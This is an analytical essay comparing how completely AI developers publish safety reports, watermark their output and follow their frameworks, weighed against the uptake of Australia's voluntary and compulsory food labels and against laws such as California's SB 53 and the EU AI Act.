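Companies earned 86% of the available points in the first four rows and 35% in the last three. Every company described what its model could do, which also helps advertise the model. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earned the point for safety evaluations.

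The reporting score is a poor guide to whether a company reports its safety evaluations. IBM and Nvidia each earned six of the seven points without reporting any. OpenAI reported safety evaluations but earned only five, because the researchers found no adequate account of its model's limitations or appropriate uses.

A yes-or-no score also doesn't show how much a company reported. Amazon got the point for safety evaluations because it reported testing its Nova models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It didn't get the point for adversarial testing because it described its methods but not the results.

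A score of zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Wang and colleagues accept that a company may have done more than it published. This matters most for commitments such as protecting a model from theft, where secrecy can be sensible. A zero for public reporting is easier to defend, since an unpublished report can't fulfil a promise to publish one. The researchers could still have missed a document, and they complain that companies often remove old pages or make important ones hard to find on their websites.

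The paper also gives Palantir two contradictory scores for protecting models from theft: zero and full marks. The average score for this commitment is 17% with the zero and 23% with full marks, and the paper reports both averages. The discrepancy doesn't affect the reporting scores, but Palantir's overall score is 37% with the zero and 47% with full marks.

### Why a flagship's score can't show breadth

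For indicators about a particular model, Wang and colleagues assessed the company's flagship at the end of 2024. They chose flagships partly because both versions of the scope clause refer to such models. But the clauses mention them only as the baseline that a new release must surpass to be covered, so the flagship is at most one of the covered models. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the commitments may also cover others.

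If an index scores only a company's flagship model, the score doesn't depend on how the company treats its other models. Releasing GPT-4.1 without a system card would not have hurt OpenAI's score in an index that assessed o3. Anthropic's score would likewise be the same with or without its report on Claude Sonnet 5 if the index covered only its most capable model. If companies care about their ranking, such an index could even lead them to report on fewer models, because it would reward them for putting all their effort into one report.

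Even a flagship model may not have a complete report of its own. Anthropic earned all seven reporting points for Claude 3.5, but the researchers took the model's limitations and intended uses from the card for an older model, Claude 3. This was reasonable because Anthropic had published an addendum for Claude 3.5 with new test results. An auditor who wanted every item restated for each model would have given a lower score.

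### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and three other universities, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their flagship models. It covers 15 areas, including training data, risk mitigation and monitoring after release. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

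The two averages aren't directly comparable, because the researchers changed the criteria and added four companies (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI). All four scored in the bottom half, which lowered the average but doesn't explain the whole fall. Midjourney and xAI scored 14 each, so even if Alibaba and DeepSeek had scored zero, the other nine companies would have averaged only about 55. The rest of the fall must come from the new criteria, from companies disclosing less, or from the departure of companies that had scored well.

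Some companies' scores fell much further than the average. Meta's dropped from 60 to 31, and Mistral's from 55 to 18. The new criteria may account for some of this, but Meta also released its flagship model, Llama 4, without a technical report.

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, although Wang and colleagues had given it 53% a year earlier. IBM may have improved, but the two scores also measure different things. For example, a company can earn points on the index for describing its training data, even if it publishes no tests for dangerous capabilities. IBM was the only company to describe its data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate it.

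The index measures disclosure, so a low score does not show whether a company tested its model. It also covers only 13 companies, though one of them is Midjourney, which is known for generating images. Comparisons limited to general-purpose language models leave such companies out.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers how companies behave as well as what they disclose. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the summer 2026 edition, it collected evidence up to 3 June on nine companies across 37 indicators, and seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas.

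| Company | Overall grade | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ |
| Meta | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

The risk assessment grade is the most relevant to safety reports because it covers tests for dangerous capabilities and testing by outsiders. It applies only to companies' current flagship models and concerns the tests they have carried out, not the ones they have promised. The reviewers criticised xAI, for example, for having no data on whether its models could automate AI research, which is a gap in the depth of its testing.

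The institute used public documents and also sent companies a survey, with questions on topics such as outside testing before release and models used only inside the company. A company could therefore get credit for work it had never published. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied. The reviewers had only public material for the other four, so some of the low grades may partly reflect a failure to answer the survey.

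The grades are also harder to reproduce than a count of documents, because each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator and the institute published only the average of their grades. The nine companies don't include Amazon, Microsoft, IBM or Nvidia, all of which signed the White House commitments.

### Why the rankings disagree about xAI

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) put xAI near the top, with a score of about 80%, in the same year that the Stanford index gave it 14 out of 100. A program searched the web for documents on 50 AI models, and three language models judged whether the documents covered each topic in detail, only mentioned it or left it out. The majority judgment decided the score, and the whole process cost less than $3.

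The two studies weight information differently. Mamirov and colleagues give 45% of the marks to safety tests and severe risks such as weapons and hacking, while the Stanford index also covers topics such as economic impact. A developer that publishes safety tests but says little about its data or its effect on society would score better with Mamirov and colleagues than on the Stanford index.

This doesn't fully explain the gap. Stanford HAI says that xAI shares no information about the risks of its models. But xAI had published a model card for Grok 4 in August 2025, and Mamirov and colleagues found that its documents on Grok 4.1 concentrated on topics such as refusals and dual-use risk (the danger that someone could use beneficial knowledge to cause harm). The index may have scored an older model, which would mean that the choice of flagship had a large effect on xAI's score. The language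 models may also have been more generous than human reviewers would have.

The provider rankings average out differences between a company's models, which the scores for the 50 individual models could reveal. The totals by topic are more useful here. Each model could earn four marks for child safety tests, or 200 across the sample, and the models lost 116 of them. They lost 148 of 200 for tests of deceptive behaviour. A brief mention may have earned part of the marks, so these totals don't give the number of models without a test.

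### The 500 most downloaded open models

Nearly all popular open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have a model card. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 498 (99.6%) had a card, but only 376 (75.2%) had what the paper calls safety-specific fields.

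The study looked for safety content by searching the cards for keywords in 12 risk categories taken from guidance by the US standards agency NIST. The most common categories were information security, with matches in 288 cards, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, with matches in 256.

The search terms for CBRN include any word beginning with "capabilit", so a card that mentions a model's "coding capabilities" would count. The results therefore don't show that half of these models had been checked for their ability to help build weapons. Similarly, "availability" counts towards information security, and "environment" counts towards environmental impact, even if the card is describing a software environment.

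The search can also miss relevant cards because its keyword list doesn't include "safety", "toxic", "jailbreak" or "red team". It could miss a card stating that outside experts had red-teamed the model and judged it safe, yet it would match a one-line warning that the model may show bias. Chae and colleagues complain that many safety sections contain only general warnings of this kind and don't describe what the developer tested.

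In a smaller study, Mamirov and colleagues found similar gaps without using the same keywords. They sorted the contents of 100 Hugging Face model cards by topic. More than 90% described the model's architecture and performance results, but only about 65% mentioned safety evaluation, often superficially. They also found 947 different section names, including 97 for information about how to use a model, so an auditor can't simply look for a heading called "Safety".

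Among the 500 models, the number of keywords in a model's card varied more with the developer than with the model's popularity. Google's and Meta's cards tended to contain many of the keywords, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation, so the most widely used models were not noticeably better documented than the others in the sample. They may still be better documented than the rest of Hugging Face, where incomplete documentation is common.

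Qwen models made up 19% of the 500 models that Chae and colleagues sampled, so Alibaba's practices had a large effect on the totals. The effect is clearest for acceptable use policies, which set out what people may not do with a model. Chae and colleagues found such policies for 21% of the models. They excluded the Qwen policy on Alibaba's website because the model cards and licences didn't refer to it. Including it would have raised the figure to about 40%. The lower figure is reasonable for someone who reads only the card, but it doesn't mean that the other 79% of models had no policy.

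### Image and video generators

Coverage is lower for programs that generate images and video. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, looked for public cards on 14 widely used generators, chosen from popularity rankings, and found cards for nine. The researchers also checked whether each card reported any tests concerning children, sexually explicit content, or child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

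Only OpenAI's cards for Sora and Sora 2 reported tests in all three areas. Its card for DALL-E 3 reported tests only for explicit content, and the other six cards reported no tests in any of these areas. Coverage was 64% when measured by the existence of a card, but 14% when measured by published tests for CSAM.

The results look different when the generators are divided according to whether their developers had signed the White House commitments:

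| Developer signed? | Generators | With a card | With CSAM tests reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Sora, Sora 2, DALL-E 3, Imagen 4, Veo 3.1, SDXL | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| No | FLUX.1, DeepSeek Janus, Z-Image, Runway Gen 4.5, Grok Imagine, Midjourney, Pika, Luma | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

The sample is small, and the companies that signed may have been the most likely to publish cards anyway. Of the eight generators from developers that hadn't signed, three have a card (FLUX.1, Janus and Z-Image). People can download all three, and downloadable models normally come with a card. Customers use the other five through the developer's own service.

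xAI has published cards for several of its language models, but Kale and colleagues found none for its image generator, Grok Imagine. An index that covers only flagship models would miss this gap. Both of Google's generators in the sample, Imagen 4 and Veo 3.1, had cards, but neither card reported the tests that the researchers were looking for.

Kale and colleagues warn that missing documents don't show that a generator lacks safeguards. Test results may also be missing because it is illegal in the United States to create CSAM deliberately, even to find out whether a model can produce it. Some developers therefore test with harmless substitutes, and others avoid such tests entirely. A card could still explain the substitute tests or the safeguards, but publishing too much could help offenders find the least protected models.

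### Agents

An agent may lack published safety tests even if the model inside it has them. The 2025 AI Agent Index examined 30 agents and found that developers had disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 13 most autonomous. Many agents run on models that already have a safety report, so an auditor who accepted that report as covering the agent would find much higher coverage.

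The stricter count seems more useful. A model that refuses to write a fraudulent email in a chat window might behave differently when it has a web browser, a user's passwords and an hour to work without supervision. Tests of the model alone wouldn't show whether it does. But the index counts what developers disclose, so the other nine developers may have tested their agents without publishing the results.

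### Effects on society

Safety reports can cover weapons and hacking in detail but include almost nothing about bias, privacy or energy use. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues examined 186 reports that developers published when they released their models, and scored each on seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the labour of the people who prepare data or moderate content.

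The sample extends well beyond flagship models. The researchers combined several public lists of models and added every official release they could find, including versions fine-tuned by the original developers but not those fine-tuned by outsiders. They counted many kinds of documents, from technical reports and system cards to blog posts and press releases, so an unusual format alone couldn't lower a company's score.

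They found that developers' reporting on these topics was sparse and often superficial, and that reporting on bias and environmental impact had declined over time. Similarly, ten of the 13 companies in the 2025 Stanford index disclosed none of the key information about environmental impact.

This study still measures depth more than breadth. It analyses reports, so it shows what developers include when they publish something, not how often they publish nothing. It also covers only part of safety reporting. The researchers excluded joint evaluations with outside bodies such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute from the figures because these mainly concern other risks, such as biological weapons. A developer could therefore do badly in this study despite having published hundreds of pages on dangerous capabilities.

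Reuel and colleagues also collected 183 sources published after the models' release, most of them written entirely by outsiders. These covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more widely and rigorously than the developers' own reports did. Outsiders can test a chatbot for bias by asking it questions, but they can't find out the cost of training it or the working conditions of its content moderators that way. If a developer leaves those topics out of its report, the public may have no reliable information about them.

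The researchers interviewed some developers to find out why they leave these topics out. The developers said that such disclosures often had low priority unless they helped to sell the product or a regulation required them. This suggests that some gaps come from a decision not to spend time on the subject rather than from a bad result to hide, although the report would look the same in either case.

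### Labels on AI output

In the White House commitments, companies also agreed to develop ways of marking AI-generated images and audio so that people could identify them. These marks resemble food labels more closely than safety reports do. One method is a watermark, a signal hidden in the content. Another is provenance data, a record of the content's origin that travels with the file. The main standard for such records is C2PA, also known as Content Credentials.

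The promise covers audio and visual content but not text. It also applies only to public systems "introduced after the watermarking system is developed", so a company didn't have to mark the output of generators it already offered. Read literally, this wording would also let a company delay its obligation by taking longer to develop a watermark.

Wang and colleagues gave companies an average of 92% for this commitment, the highest of the eight commitments. But eight of the 16 companies made no image or audio models and received full marks by default. The other eight averaged about 84%. Six of them had full marks, Stability AI had 75%, and Apple had zero.

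| Treatment of the eight companies with nothing to mark | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full marks | 92% |
| Left out of the average | 84% |
| Zero | 42% |

Leaving them out is fairest, because a company with nothing to label has neither kept nor broken a promise to label it. Even the 84% includes some points awarded by default. Amazon, for example, received the point for marking audio because its Nova models didn't produce audio.

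These percentages are based on whether companies have developed suitable tools, so they don't measure the share of AI images that carry a mark or the share of image generators that add one. Amazon and Adobe both received full scores, but only Amazon's evidence amounted to a claim of complete coverage for a product. Amazon said that every image and video from Nova had a watermark. Adobe earned its points mainly for a web app that lets creators add Content Credentials to their own work, and for supporting the same credentials in its Firefly image generator.

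An auditor would need to list each company's image generators, create pictures with all of them and check the files to measure coverage properly. Provenance data is fairly easy to check because C2PA is an open standard. Hidden watermarks are harder to check because an outsider may need the developer's own detector. The companies also promised to provide these detectors, and Amazon had one for its older Titan image generator.

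The Future of Life Institute included watermarking in its 2026 index and praised Google DeepMind for "strong watermark protection". But watermarking is only one of nine indicators in the index's grade for current harms, alongside topics such as user privacy and military use, so the grade can't show how many of a company's generators mark their output.

A mark is also less durable than a label printed on a packet, because it can disappear after the image leaves the generator. Kale and colleagues report that offenders strip provenance data from files, and that altering part of an image can destroy a watermark. With an open model, users may be able to edit the code so that it never adds the watermark. A company could therefore mark every image its generators produce while many of the images in circulation carry no mark.

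## Do targets, brand-wide rules or laws raise coverage?

Australia and New Zealand set targets for the Health Star Rating and warned companies that a law might follow. Companies missed every target, and most packaged foods still lack the stars. By contrast, when Australian law required country-of-origin labels, 91% of the foods it covered had them within a year of the deadline.

### Targets with a threat attached

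After reviewing the scheme's first five years, food ministers kept the stars voluntary but set targets of 50% of intended products by November 2023, 60% by November 2024 and 70% by November 2025. According to FSANZ's *Call for submissions* (2026), ministers said they would consider making the stars mandatory if the industry missed the 2025 target.

In Australia, official uptake was 32% at the deadline for the 50% target and 39% two years later at the deadline for the 70% target, so the shortfall grew from 18 percentage points to 31. Companies added the stars to about 1,900 more intended products in those two years. They needed nearly 8,800 more to reach 70%, which would have taken another nine years at that rate.

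The threat may have had some effect, since the official figure rose by seven points. But the George Institute's independent count was 37% in both 2023 and 2025, excluding packs with only the energy icon. Health and consumer groups used that figure in The George Institute's *Leading public health and consumer groups stand by to support Food Ministers* (2026).

The target was weak partly because it applied to the whole market. A company that labelled 100 more products would have raised Australian uptake by less than 0.4 points, and would still have faced a mandate if its competitors did nothing. The threatened penalty was also mild, because a company that held out would only have to add the same labels several years later. Waiting was therefore the best choice for a company with poor ratings. Companies that had already labelled their products had less to fear, and some told FSANZ that a mandate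 would create an even playing field.

In February 2026 a majority of ministers asked FSANZ to prepare a proposal to make the stars compulsory. According to the Food Ministers' Meeting communiqué (2026), low uptake had limited the scheme's effectiveness and undermined consumers' trust. The first public consultation ran from May to early July and drew over 380 submissions (FSANZ, *Health Star Rating proposal progresses to the next stage*).

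The second consultation opened on 28 October, about six weeks later than planned, and closes on 23 December. FSANZ (2026) originally planned for its board to finish in late April 2027 and notify ministers in mid-May. The stars remain voluntary in the meantime.

FSANZ's *P1067 Health Star Rating System* proposes at least three years for companies to change their labels and a separate two-year period for selling existing stock. If the law changed in mid-2027 and the two periods ran one after the other, some packs without stars could still be on sale in 2032, 18 years after the scheme began.

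A mandate must also define which products it covers. FSANZ's proposal covers most packaged foods for retail sale that must have a nutrition panel. In the first consultation this included eggs and sugar, which are not intended products, so the current 39% would not be a fair baseline for judging the new law. The food industry wants clearer limits and has asked FSANZ to confirm, for example, that a product made for cafés would not need stars just because a shop might sell it.

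### The industry's objections

When the first consultation opened, the Australian Food and Grocery Council (AFGC) said the industry was happy with the voluntary system, according to a news report carried by Head Topics. By July the council supported a mandate in principle, but its submission, *P1067* (2026), made that support conditional on public education, an evaluation of the results and a fuller assessment of costs.

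AFGC estimates that relabelling would cost Australian companies between A$290 million and A$510 million. It took low and high costs for ten types of food from a US government model, drew random values between them 100,000 times and added up the results. The totals work out to an average of about A$21,000 for each product without stars.

The true average is probably lower. AFGC assumed that no company could combine the new label with a redesign it had already planned, and describes the result as a ceiling. In its main scenario for pregnancy warnings on alcohol, FSANZ assumed that half the products could combine the changes, at 30% of the full cost. The same assumptions would reduce AFGC's range to about A$190–330 million. A cost calculator in AFGC's submission puts updating the artwork on 200 products at an average of only A$4,465 each. The US model also includes costs such as discarded packaging,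 which may explain part of the difference.

But AFGC's estimate also assumes that the 39% of products with stars won't need new labels. In its *Preliminary consideration of costs and benefits* (2026), FSANZ expects some of them to need changes, for example because companies could no longer show the stars together with energy and nutrient figures. In all, FSANZ thinks about 70% of packaged foods could need new labels.

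Imports should be less of an obstacle than they seem. About a third of the foods that FSANZ checked in shops in 2025 were imported. Importers that already put stickers on foreign packs to meet local rules could add the stars to the same sticker, though they might need a larger one.

FSANZ calculates that the benefits would outweigh the cost of new labels if the stars cut health costs from overweight and obesity by 0.03% to 0.06% over ten years. It concludes that a mandate is likely to bring a net benefit. AFGC objects that this calculation shows how much the stars would need to achieve without showing that they will achieve it. The objection is fair because FSANZ had not yet estimated the effect on health.

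However, the calculation also makes the dispute over label costs less important than whether compulsory stars would change what people eat. AFGC says its cost estimate is 68% to 152% higher than FSANZ's. Even at the top of that range, the required reduction in health costs would be only about 0.15%.

The evidence that Health Star Ratings help consumers is mixed. FSANZ found that seven in ten consumers use the stars at least sometimes, but two-thirds don't understand that they are only for comparing similar foods. AFGC says studies have not clearly shown that the stars improve diets or reduce obesity. Alexandra Jones of the George Institute replies that consumers "simply can't use" a system that is missing from most products. If she is right, studies of the voluntary scheme will underestimate what a compulsory one could do, but they can't show by how much.

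### The argument over the formula

The juice industry complains that diet soft drinks score higher than pure fruit juice. In December 2026, FoodProcessing's *Have your say on the new Australian Dietary Guidelines* reported that the draft guidelines move juice to the "choose little, if any" category. This weakens the industry's case but doesn't settle whether diet soft drinks deserve their higher scores.

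Some critics want the formula to consider how processed a food is. AFGC's Duncan Craig says this would penalise nutritious foods such as wholegrain bread and some yoghurts, and that too little evidence links processing itself to poor health. AFGC wants to keep the current formula, with a few technical changes.

Health bodies generally don't want the argument over the formula to delay the mandate. Danielle McMullen, president of the Australian Medical Association, said mandating the stars "must be the first priority", followed by regular reviews of the formula. In its *Submission to FSANZ Proposal P1067*, Dietitians Australia supports a mandate but says parts of the system need strengthening. Cancer Council (2026) cites a poll in which 80% of Australians supported compulsory stars.

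FSANZ supports reviewing the formula once the new dietary guidelines are final, according to FoodProcessing's *Mandatory Health Star Rating revised for a second consultation*. If the formula changes soon after the mandate begins, companies may have to print new ratings on packs they have only just redesigned, but FSANZ's preliminary costing assumes that they will change their labels only once.

### Labelling a whole brand

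Nutri-Score is voluntary in France, but a company that registers a brand must put the label on all of that brand's products. France uses this rule to try to limit selective labelling. EU law restricts compulsory national labels that obstruct trade between member states, so France may not be able to require much more alone.

The rule can raise or lower coverage, because it removes the option of labelling only part of a brand. Suppose a company has two brands of six foods each. One has four healthy foods and two unhealthy ones, and the other has two healthy and four unhealthy. The company gains $30,000 a year from each label on a healthy food and loses money on each label on an unhealthy one. If free to choose, it will label only the six healthy foods.

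| Loss from each label on an unhealthy food | Coverage if the company can choose products | Coverage if it must label whole brands |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 50% | 100% |
| $20,000 | 50% | 50% |
| $70,000 | 50% | 0% |

In the middle row, the company labels every food in its healthier brand and none in the other. Coverage is still 50%, but two of the labelled foods are now unhealthy. Shoppers can compare all the foods within the healthier brand, but the company hides most of its poor ratings by leaving the other brand unlabelled.

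There is little direct evidence of the rule's effect. Access to Nutrition Initiative's *Responsible Labelling* (2024) looked at 30 large food companies, 26 of which operated in markets with voluntary labels that can show a food to be unhealthy. Only three provided evidence that they had Nutri-Score on more than 80% of their products in at least three of the seven European countries that had endorsed it. One provided evidence of similar coverage for Health Stars in Australia, and none did for New Zealand.

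These results don't show that the brand-wide rule works better than the Australian approach. The companies supplied much of the evidence themselves, the organisation did not verify it independently, and the number of companies selling food in each market may differ. Many companies said they labelled only certain ranges or brands, which Nutri-Score's rules allow. The findings don't show whether the companies chose those brands for their good ratings.

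Companies can also stop using the label. Danone withdrew Nutri-Score from some products, including drinkable yoghurts, after the revised formula gave them worse grades. A brand-wide rule can't prevent a company from leaving the scheme, and may encourage it to do so if a new formula lowers the grades of a brand's best-selling products.

### Compulsory and voluntary labels in the same shops

Australia introduced its country-of-origin label in July 2016, two years after the stars. The label became compulsory for most foods in July 2018 but stayed voluntary for others, including biscuits, confectionery, crisps and soft drinks. Jones and colleagues counted both labels in the same four Sydney supermarkets. Their figures for the stars include packs that show only the energy icon.

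| Survey year | Origin label, compulsory | Origin label, voluntary | Health Stars, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 16% | 2% | 28% |
| 2018 | 77% | 31% | 37% |
| 2019 | 91% | 42% | 41% |
| 2021 | 91% | 47% | 42% |
| 2023 | 93% | 48% | 39% |

Most of the change came before the law took effect. The institute's staff normally visit shops in March and April, so companies had probably put the compulsory label on about three-quarters of products before the July 2018 deadline. The stars had reached only 39% nine years after their launch.

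The 93% and 39% refer to different sets of foods, but the paper also gives figures for the 22,147 foods eligible for both labels in 2023. Of these, 18,521 (84%) had the origin label and 8,572 (39%) had the stars or energy icon. Half of the 22,147 had the origin label but not the stars.

The two labels differ in more than their legal status. An origin label doesn't rate the food, and it can help sell the product. The government recognised that shoppers may treat Australian origin as a sign of quality or safety, or buy a product to support local jobs. Few companies would lose sales by printing an origin label, whereas a half-star rating may put customers off.

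Comparing the compulsory and voluntary origin labels avoids most of this problem, because the label is the same. The coverage gap between them was 45 percentage points in 2023. But the foods are different, and the government left the label voluntary where it believed shoppers cared less about origin, so companies would have had less reason to label those foods even without any law. However, a company that had to change its bread labels may have updated its biscuit labels at the same time, which would have narrowed the gap.

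Use of the voluntary origin label also suggests that poor ratings don't explain all the missing stars. More than half of the foods for which the origin label was voluntary didn't carry it, even though it wouldn't have given them a bad score. Companies may not have bothered, or may have preferred to use the space for something else.

Even with the law in force, 1,356 products that the researchers classed as legally requiring an origin label had none in 2023. Some companies may have broken the law despite the risk of large fines, but the researchers may also have misclassified a few products. Jones and colleagues conclude that Australia should mandate the stars without delay. The George Institute campaigns for this, but the evidence that a law greatly raises coverage comes from counts that other researchers could repeat.

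### California's law on frontier models

California's SB 53 has made some AI safety reporting compulsory since 1 January 2026. A developer must publish a report on its website by the day it deploys a new or "substantially modified" frontier model, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The state attorney general enforces the law, and fines can reach $1 million per violation.

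The law is clearer on timing than the White House and Seoul commitments, which set no deadline. The basic report must give the model's release date, intended uses, kinds of output and a way to contact the developer. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risks. A smaller developer could therefore comply without publishing any safety tests, and its document would then not count as a safety report.

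Suppose a developer releases a flagship trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, a mid-sized model trained with 2 × 10^25, and a small language model and an image generator trained with less than 10^25 each. California's law covers only the flagship, so the developer could reach 100% coverage under the law by reporting on one of its four models. Models used only internally don't need a release report either, though a large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it governs their use.

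The law doesn't define "substantially modified", so each developer first decides for itself whether an update requires a report. The attorney general could disagree and sue. Until a court or the legislature settles the meaning, two developers could make similar updates and reach different conclusions.

Google's Deep Think update of February 2026 shows why the definition matters. If the update ran on Gemini 3 Pro, as Google said, the legal question would be whether it substantially modified that model. If it ran on the unreleased Gemini 3.1 Pro, as Gallagher suspects, Google may have deployed a new model a week before publishing that model's card. Either way, SB 53 would apply only if the model exceeded the computing threshold. Gallagher presents the case as a failure to follow Google's own framework, not as a proven breach of the law.

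The law was also in force when xAI released Grok 4.20 in beta, apparently 49 days before its system card. This doesn't prove that xAI broke the law, because it could have published the required information elsewhere, and the training computation may have been below the threshold. Unlike an auditor of food labels, an outsider checking whether a report was late must first find out how much computation the developer used.

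### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, as Gallagher explains. New York based the final version on California's approach, so a model too small to be covered by one law will probably not be covered by the other. A framework applies to a company's models in general, so requiring one does not by itself lead to a report on each model.

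The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. In the example above, the EU threshold would cover the mid-sized model as well as the flagship. The small language model would have lighter duties, such as technical documentation and a public summary of its training data. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

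Developers can show they meet these duties by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on each systemic-risk model before releasing it. They need to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, so the AI Office could read a full report that the public never sees. Meta declined to sign when the Code came out in 2025, but the Act still applies to the company.

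The European Commission has given more guidance than California on modified models, at least when an outside company modifies them. Its guidelines generally treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Most fine-tuning uses far less. A developer's own later versions normally count as the same model, so they may require an updated report instead of a new one.

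### Does the law make companies follow their frameworks?

The clearest dispute of 2026 was about safeguards, not a missing report. In February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated High for hacking. Gallagher argues that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, that rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the company meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods.

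Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was clear. If they are right, OpenAI may have broken the law as well as its own policy, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Gallagher reports no enforcement action over the release, and says no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model goes on sale.

A duty to follow published promises may also lead companies to promise less. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which stayed voluntary. Companies can narrow a legal document just as they narrow a pledge's scope clause, and the law then holds them only to the narrower version.

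Gallagher wants an independent body to write minimum standards, much as one does for company accounts in the United States. Dean Ball, whom she cites as a defender of SB 53's flexibility, argues that the technology is changing too fast for lawmakers to define the best standards. His objection is stronger against rules on what reports must contain than against rules on which models they must cover. Lawmakers may not know which hacking tests will be useful in two years, but they can require a report on every model a company releases without specifying the tests.
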